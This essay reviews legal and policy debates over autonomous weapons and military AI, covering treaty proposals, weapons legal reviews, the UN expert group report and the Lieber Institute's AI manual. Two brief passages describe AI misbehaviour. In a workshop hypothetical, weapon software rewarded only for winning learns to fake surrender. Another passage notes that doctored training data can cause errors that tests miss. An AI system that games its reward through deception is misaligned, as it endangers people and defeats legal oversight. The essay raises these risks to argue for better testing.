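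He is right about the drone as a weapon, but few of its serious critics had claimed otherwise. Philip Alston, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, wrote in 2010 that a missile fired from a drone was legally no different from one fired from a helicopter, and that what mattered was whether the particular strike was lawful. People still argue about particular strikes, and they can object to one without thinking that drones are illegal. In August 2021 an American crew in Kabul followed a white car for hours and then killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in a strike that the Pentagon later admitted was a mistake.

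Critics sometimes overstate the record too. The New Daily (2016) wrote that leaked papers showed nine out of ten people killed were the "wrong people". The figure came from one five-month period of a campaign in Afghanistan and counted everyone killed who wasn't the intended target, which could include other fighters.

The evidence about emotions is also weaker than Nasu suggests. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found in 2013 that US Air Force drone pilots received mental health diagnoses at about the same rate as other pilots, after adjusting for differences between the groups. This shows that the work affects drone pilots, but not that they are as reluctant to fire as other pilots. It also has little bearing on autonomous weapons. If drone crews hesitate because of their feelings, that is a reason to worry about a weapon that attacks with no crew watching.

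### The case for a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross bases its 2021 proposal on what the user of an autonomous weapon knows. Someone who launches one doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack, which makes it hard to judge whether the strike is lawful. The Red Cross would let a munition search for and attack rocket trucks for an hour in an area without civilians, because the commander can foresee what it will encounter. It also has an ethical objection to machines that target people, because a sensor reading would then determine whether a person dies.

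Two months after the episode came out, the Red Cross's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly urged states to agree on binding rules by 2026, a deadline that states have missed.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a treaty, and one of its members has an answer to Korpela. When Reeves asked whether the campaign had any valid concerns, Korpela conceded that algorithms could go wrong and even cause mass casualties. He mentioned "race conditions", faults that depend on the order in which things happen. For instance, two drones in a swarm might both attack because neither has yet heard from the other. His remedy was constant testing and the Pentagon's ethical principles.

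But the Pentagon can change its own principles. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that a January memo on AI had apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It called on governments meeting in Geneva to push back. The Arms Control Association, however, found only that the memo implied the department would reassess earlier restraints, and the 2023 directive containing the requirement hadn't been withdrawn. Even so, a treaty is harder to revise than a directive. It would restrain the United States only if the United States joined, which looks unlikely for now.

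A treaty could also give armies that fight together a common standard. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight", as The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, points out. Nasu and Korpela reply that any text broad enough for everyone to sign would be too vague to matter. They seem to have a point, since the UN expert group's final report mostly repeats existing law, but that doesn't rule out a narrower and stricter treaty among willing states.

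### Rules of engagement inside the machine

Nasu and Korpela were working on an alternative to a ban. Commanders give soldiers *rules of engagement*, orders on when they may use force, which combine legal limits with policy. They had been discussing how to fit autonomous systems into those rules when Korpela suggested building the rules into the machines instead. Nasu stressed that engineers would program a set of technical limits rather than load a law book into a robot. These limits would have a fixed foundation and data that could be adjusted when policy changed.

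Reeves doubted that it could work. Even soldiers struggle to tell a civilian from a civilian who is taking part in the fighting, he said, and the distinction has become less clear over the past 20 or 30 years. Korpela himself had given the example of a 15-year-old in Ukraine who used his own drone to help direct artillery fire. On camera he would look like a boy with a toy, even though he could lose his protection as a civilian while he was directing fire.

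Korpela said he believed a machine could make such distinctions, but then described an easier case, in which a robot stands beside a soldier at a checkpoint. As someone approaches, the robot follows the same escalating steps as the soldier, starting with warnings. The designers could leave out lethal force altogether. Because the robot can take more risk than a soldier, it can wait longer to find out whether a driver is hostile or just confused. This is the most convincing idea in the episode because nobody has to trust the machine with the hardest decision.

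Reeves suggested that removing emotion would help too, and Korpela said the same of fear and fatigue. But Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who supports a ban, argues in Revista IDEES that robots won't hesitate to commit atrocities. Both effects are plausible, since a machine won't shoot in panic but also won't refuse an unlawful order unless someone has designed it to.

Nasu went beyond the checkpoint example and said the limits should ensure that autonomous weapons "always and fully comply" with the law. He called distinction a technical problem that needs legal input. Distinction is partly technical, but the military still has to choose how certain the software must be, and in his post on the Kargu-2, Nasu had doubted that software could recognize every fighter who was out of the fight. Proportionality is even harder, because a target's value changes as the battle does. Limits on area, time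 and type of target are much more realistic, and the revised directive already requires similar ones.

### The commander's part

Reeves also asked whether responsibility might shift from commanders to the people who develop and buy these systems. Korpela didn't really answer. He said commanders should see the machines as part of their formation, and he worried more that commanders would leave new drones locked in a shipping container. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said more firmly that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

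That is the right starting point, but the legal doctrine of command responsibility doesn't fit well. It makes commanders criminally liable when they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and a machine can't commit a crime. A commander would instead answer for the decision to use the weapon, given what he or she knew about it. Most of that knowledge comes from earlier tests by other people. Reeves therefore had a point, because a commander could follow every instruction and still cause a disaster if a test team had missed a fault.

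Near the end, Korpela predicted that within 20 years it could be a war crime to fire an ordinary artillery shell, because nobody can call it back. He compared this to air forces, which he said no longer drop unguided bombs, but US intelligence estimated in late 2023 that 40 to 45 percent of the air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided. The law requires armies to take feasible precautions, so an army with plenty of guided shells may sometimes have to use them. An army without any can still fire ordinary shells at a lawful target.

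Nasu also wondered how many people would still be seriously considering a ban in ten years. About four years after the recording, dozens of states still want binding rules.

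## The institute's work on military AI in 2025 and 2026

While diplomats argued about a treaty, the Lieber Institute focused on what existing law requires of military AI. In August 2025 Articles of War ran five posts linked to CyCon, a yearly conference on cyber conflict that a NATO cyber defense center hosts in Tallinn, Estonia. Kubo Mačák, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, opened the series with *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict CyCon 2025 Series* (2025). The posts preview a book he is editing for the Lieber Studies, with chapters by 24 experts. He expected it to appear in 2026, but in July of that year two contributors still called it forthcoming.

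Mačák's examples cover much more than the drones in Nasu's posts. They include Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets without human intervention; Israel's Lavender program, which flags suspected Hamas members from their patterns of life; and a machine-learning tool that the UN refugee agency built to forecast where people will flee. Of these, only Iron Dome is a weapon, and much of the series is about software that doesn't fire weapons.

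### Old rules and new software

Antonio Coco of Essex Law School wrote about the current law in *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025). He begins with "technological neutrality", which means that the law applies whatever tools an army uses, so a commander who may not shell a bakery may not attack it with a drone either. States broadly accept this principle, but it doesn't settle how closely a person must supervise the drone or who is responsible for its mistakes. Coco also warns that software trained on data may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar places.

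The UN expert group's draft of May 2025 proposed two tiers of rules for autonomous weapon systems. States would ban systems that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or have effects their operators can't anticipate and control. They would regulate the rest through legal reviews, human control and safeguards against bias. The law already forbids most of what the ban lists, so the ban adds little and the regulations matter more.

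Coco thought the draft was a step towards a binding instrument. That was optimistic, because the group's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, focuses more on the people using the software. In *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), she argues that lawyers imagine an ideal decision-maker who is rational, unbiased and in control of the technology. AI companies advertise similar qualities in their products. If the legal ideal is a decision without emotion or bias, it is hard to explain why a human should make it.

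Greipl replies that neither the human nor the machine is neutral. Developers build their assumptions into an AI decision-support system, which then influences what its users notice and trust. Her example is software that detects threats by analyzing how people walk. A civilian with a disability may move in a way that the training data didn't include, and the software may flag him as a threat. An officer who already expects to find fighters in the area probably won't catch the error.

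She also points out that the software's calculation differs from a legal judgment. A score of 0.9 might mean that a man walks much like the fighters in the training data. The commander has to decide whether he is either a fighter or a civilian taking part in the fighting, and a resemblance can't settle that.

Greipl doubts that giving officers more time to check would be enough. She wants scrutiny of a system's assumptions to start with the decision to invest in it and continue after its use. She somewhat exaggerates the law's ideal, since lawyers judge commanders by what was reasonable given the information they had, which already allows for human limits. But her example doesn't depend on that ideal, because the officer at the screen can't repair a gap in the training data and may not know it exists.

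In *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), Colonel Eric Pouw and Brigadier General Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy ask how many of these problems AI causes. They trace some to the law, whose terms, such as "excessive" harm, were vague long before AI. Others come from cyberspace, where soldiers and civilians share networks and an operation can disable a system without breaking anything. The rest come from AI in general and would also arise with an AI-enabled drone.

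Pouw and Pijpers imagine two states using the same malware against a common enemy. The malware chooses its own targets, disables several military systems and severely disrupts civilian ones. State A considers this an "attack", which the First Additional Protocol defines as an act of violence, so it must apply the specific rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. State B considers it an ordinary military operation, presumably because it thinks an attack requires injury or physical damage. State B still has to take "constant care" to spare civilians, but doesn't think the more detailed rules bind it.

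Pouw and Pijpers fear that states will design operations to stay just below the threshold for an attack. AI increases the temptation because it can cause wide disruption quickly and with little human involvement. But even under State B's narrow definition, an operation is an attack if its planners can expect the malware to cut off a hospital's power and kill patients, because the definition covers deaths however the operation causes them.

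### The dispute over weapons legal reviews

The last post in the series is *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), by Netta Goussac, a researcher at SIPRI, and Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland and a senior fellow of the Lieber Institute. They argue that states need to adapt their weapons legal reviews to AI. AI has so many military uses that states must decide which programs to review and against which rules. Its reliability is hard to test, its developers keep changing it, and companies hold much of the information that reviewers need.

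Two days later, Michael Meier proposed a different reform in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025). Meier, who used to review the Army's new weapons, was responding to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's July 2025 directive ordering the military to get cheap drones to its units quickly. Ukraine had used more than 300 drone models, some costing under $1,000, and its soldiers were modifying them to drop grenades or carry anti-tank munitions.

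Meier thought it unrealistic to send such changes to a senior lawyer in the Pentagon. He wanted to delegate reviews to military lawyers nearer the front, with central reviewers helping to keep decisions consistent. He also wanted a procedure for modified weapons in which the reviewer would consider a new review after a significant change.

Goussac and Liivoja also want reviews to keep up with faster purchasing, but Meier's plan works best for changes that a lawyer can see. If soldiers attach a grenade to a reconnaissance drone, a brigade's lawyer can watch test drops, see how far the grenades land from the target and advise against using them over a crowded street. But a few flights won't show the lawyer how often a recognition program mistakes farm trucks for rocket trucks. A lawyer on the commander's staff may also find it harder to reject a weapon that the commander's own soldiers built.

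The two proposals would fit together if front-line lawyers reviewed new munitions and local conditions while a central team with engineers reviewed the software. Meier doesn't suggest this division, but the central help he has in mind would allow it. Germany offers some precedent for moving reviews closer to operations. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano report in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that it reviews its cyber tools alongside operational planning.

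It is also disputed whether the United States has to conduct reviews at all. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires them, but the United States isn't a party. Meier explains that the Pentagon has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974 and denies that customary law obliges it to. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, find another basis for requiring reviews in the Geneva Conventions, which bind the United States. Article 1 of the Conventions requires states to "ensure respect" for the law, and in their view, a state that fields military AI without checking it has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. The argument is plausible, but Article 1 doesn't mention reviews, so a government can keep treating them as optional.

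### Reviewing software that learns and changes

Suppose an army wants to buy the loitering munition that searches for rocket trucks. Its lawyers must first establish what the software does. Article 36 covers a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", which clearly includes the munition but may not include a program that only marks trucks on an officer's screen. Goussac and Liivoja recommend looking at each function and asking whether international law regulates it. This is sensible because the program on the screen can lead to the same mistaken strike as the munition.

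The lawyers then need to know where the army will use the munition and whether the software was trained for such places. A program trained on pictures of dry farmland in summer may fail in a snowy town. Goussac and Liivoja therefore want reviewers to state whether the weapon is lawful and, if so, under what conditions. The army might approve the munition for open country in daylight and forbid it in towns.

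Test results are harder to interpret than for an artillery shell. Engineers often can't explain why the software labeled a particular truck as it did, so they can't be sure how it will treat the next one. An enemy might also have slipped doctored images into the training data, causing mistakes that tests under normal conditions wouldn't reveal. The company may regard its data as a trade secret, so it makes sense to settle access in the purchase contract. According to Vestner and Borgesano, an army that buys the munition from another country can't rely on the seller's review.

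Software that learns by trial and error might discover an illegal tactic. At a workshop in Singapore in April 2026, Dora Velenczei gave the example of perfidy, which includes pretending to surrender to kill an enemy. If engineers reward a system only for winning simulated battles, it might learn that a false surrender signal helps it win. Velenczei proposed that reviewers check which signals the system can send and which behavior its training rewards, have testers try to provoke deception, and require human oversight whenever the system deals with surrender signals or medical symbols.

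Vestner and Borgesano borrow a test from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, to determine when an update requires a new legal review. Under this test, significant changes require a new review, but minor changes that don't alter the operational effects do not.

This can be difficult to apply. In an example with invented numbers, engineers retrain the munition to find rocket trucks under camouflage nets, then test it on 100 rocket trucks and 200 farm trucks. The old version found 70 of the rocket trucks and mistook one farm truck for a target. The new version finds 90 but mistakes four farm trucks for targets, because a tarpaulin over hay looks like a net. Overall accuracy rises from about 90 to 95 percent, but the risk to a farmer quadruples. A reviewer who looked only at overall accuracy might call the update a minor improvement, so the army should separately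 measure the errors that endanger civilians.

Software that keeps learning in the field is harder still to review, because nobody has tested the version that carries out the strike. Vestner and Borgesano suggest repeated reviews, even during active hostilities. Freezing the software before each mission and testing any new version before using it would be simpler, but the munition would adapt more slowly.

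Even a perfect review couldn't establish whether four farm trucks in 200 is too many, because existing law sets no threshold. Goussac and Liivoja conclude that reviews are "essential but insufficient" because they apply rules states have already agreed on and can't determine how much human involvement the law should require.

### The UN expert group's final report

States could have answered some of these questions through the UN expert group. The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Because the group works by consensus, even Russia and the United States had to accept its statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment.

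The consensus may be shallow. A subtitle on EJIL: Talk!, a blog on international law, raises the question of whether states reached "Consensus Without Agreement" on how to characterize the weapons. States have argued for over a decade about the word "lethal", as Mei Ching Liu explained at the Singapore workshop. Some want to keep it so that the rules cover only deadly systems. Others object that lethality depends on how an army uses a weapon. For example, a munition that kills nobody when it destroys an unstaffed radar could later be used against a staffed one.

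*How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, a post on the Lieber Institute's blog, defends the report even though the report mostly restates existing law.

If states had agreed on a treaty when the group first met in 2017, it would probably have covered lethal autonomous weapons but not AI decision-support systems, which have since become central to targeting. The institute's own project on AI law also began with those weapons and later expanded to include decision-support software.

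But armies have also used that time to adopt the technology. The ICRC (2026) observed in March that armies already use autonomous weapon systems against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. It warned that looser limits on where these weapons are used and what they target, along with swarms and AI in targeting, could erode existing legal restraints. The US government wants to spend more than $50 billion on AI-enabled military capabilities in fiscal 2027, according to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age*, part of the blog's series on the 2026 conference. States banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them, but autonomous weapons may be much harder to give up by the time the experts report back in 2028.

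Critics of the report disagree with the blog post mainly about what should have come next. Human Rights Watch complained that the text understated the group's progress but still thought it was enough to begin negotiating a treaty. Brazil had already said in September 2025, on behalf of 42 countries, that they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research.

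According to WILPF, a women's peace organization, the Red Cross had asked during the talks for the text to go beyond restating existing rules by clarifying how they apply to autonomous weapons and adding specific measures for the problems these weapons raise. This is a better standard for judging the report, because an engineer who reads that human control is necessary still doesn't know when an operator must be able to call off the munition, or how many farm trucks it may mistake for targets.

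In the American view, existing law and national policy are mostly enough to regulate military AI. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes how the United States helped draft the group's eleven guiding principles of 2019, under which people can't delegate legal responsibility to machines. The Pentagon puts the principles into practice through its own directives and law-of-war manual.

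### The AI manual

The institute's largest AI project, the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, is also based on existing law. Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts lead the project, and Klaudia Klonowska is its managing director. They intend the manual as a practical guide for commanders and their legal advisers. Drafting began on January 15, 2025.

Watts explained the method at the Singapore workshop, which the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law held to support the project. The method is modeled on the Tallinn Manual, according to the centre's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026). The drafters rely on the accepted sources of international law, such as treaties and custom, and don't try to create new rules. Specialists write the text, editors revise it, and a "red team" then looks for weaknesses. The project will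 also consult international experts and states. Scott Sullivan, one of the drafters, is the project's main technology adviser, according to Lawfare's *Scott Sullivan*.

The manual will cover autonomous weapon systems, AI decision-support systems and cyber operations. Watts listed four main difficulties: how people and machines work together, how the law classifies data, how to deal with software that nobody can fully explain, and how enemies might exploit its weaknesses.

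Watts wants the manual to record the range of reasonable legal views instead of promoting one. This is honest, and states may find it easier to accept, but it limits how much the manual can help a commander. State A calls the malware an attack and State B doesn't, so the manual may have to present both readings. A legal adviser would learn which arguments support each side but would still have to choose.

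The Singapore participants disagreed about an even more basic question, whether existing law is sufficient. Zhixiong Huang argued that it is not and that states need a treaty. Pisal Chanty thought it was an adequate basis for regulating decision-support systems, and attributed the difficulty to biased data, rushed decisions and users who trust the software too much. Mun-eon Park discussed the accountability problem on which Nasu and Marta Bo disagree. He said that someone who foresees unlawful harm and goes ahead anyway may be criminally liable, but that intent becomes harder to prove when an autonomous system has influenced the decision.

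Colonel Bagus Jatmiko said that countries that buy AI abroad may lack the skills to audit it, and that software trained on foreign data may misidentify ships in Indonesian waters. Most of the manual's named partners are American or European, so it needs workshops like this one to also reflect the experience of countries that don't build the systems.

Other partners have worked on narrower subjects. The US Naval War College held a workshop on AI and maritime law in autumn 2025 and another on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials in spring 2026. At the end of November 2026, the Lieber Institute still expected the project to run into 2027, while the Singapore center lists the manual for 2028. Like the Tallinn Manual, the new manual won't bind any state.

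### AI in multinational operations

The institute devoted its annual workshop, on November 5–7, 2025, to the use of AI by countries that fight together. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, led the workshop. According to the Lieber Institute's events page, participants were to analyze how different states evaluate military AI, from targeting software to autonomous weapon systems. The discussion contributed to the manual.

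Its main subject was "legal interoperability", the ability of allies to operate together when different treaties bind them or they read the same rules differently. For example, American software might mark the rocket truck for an allied pilot to destroy. If the ally has joined the First Additional Protocol, it must review new weapons under Article 36, but its lawyers may never have examined the American program. They might not even agree that Article 36 covers software that only gives advice.

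Whatever they decide about the review, the pilot's commander must take feasible precautions to verify the target. It would help to see the drone's video and to know how often the software is wrong in that kind of town, but the Americans might classify the error rate, or the company might withhold it. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states could at least tell each other how they conduct reviews, at what stages and against which standards, while keeping the results secret. That would give the ally some reason to trust the program, but the commander would still have to decide about this truck, perhaps after asking for another drone to look at it.
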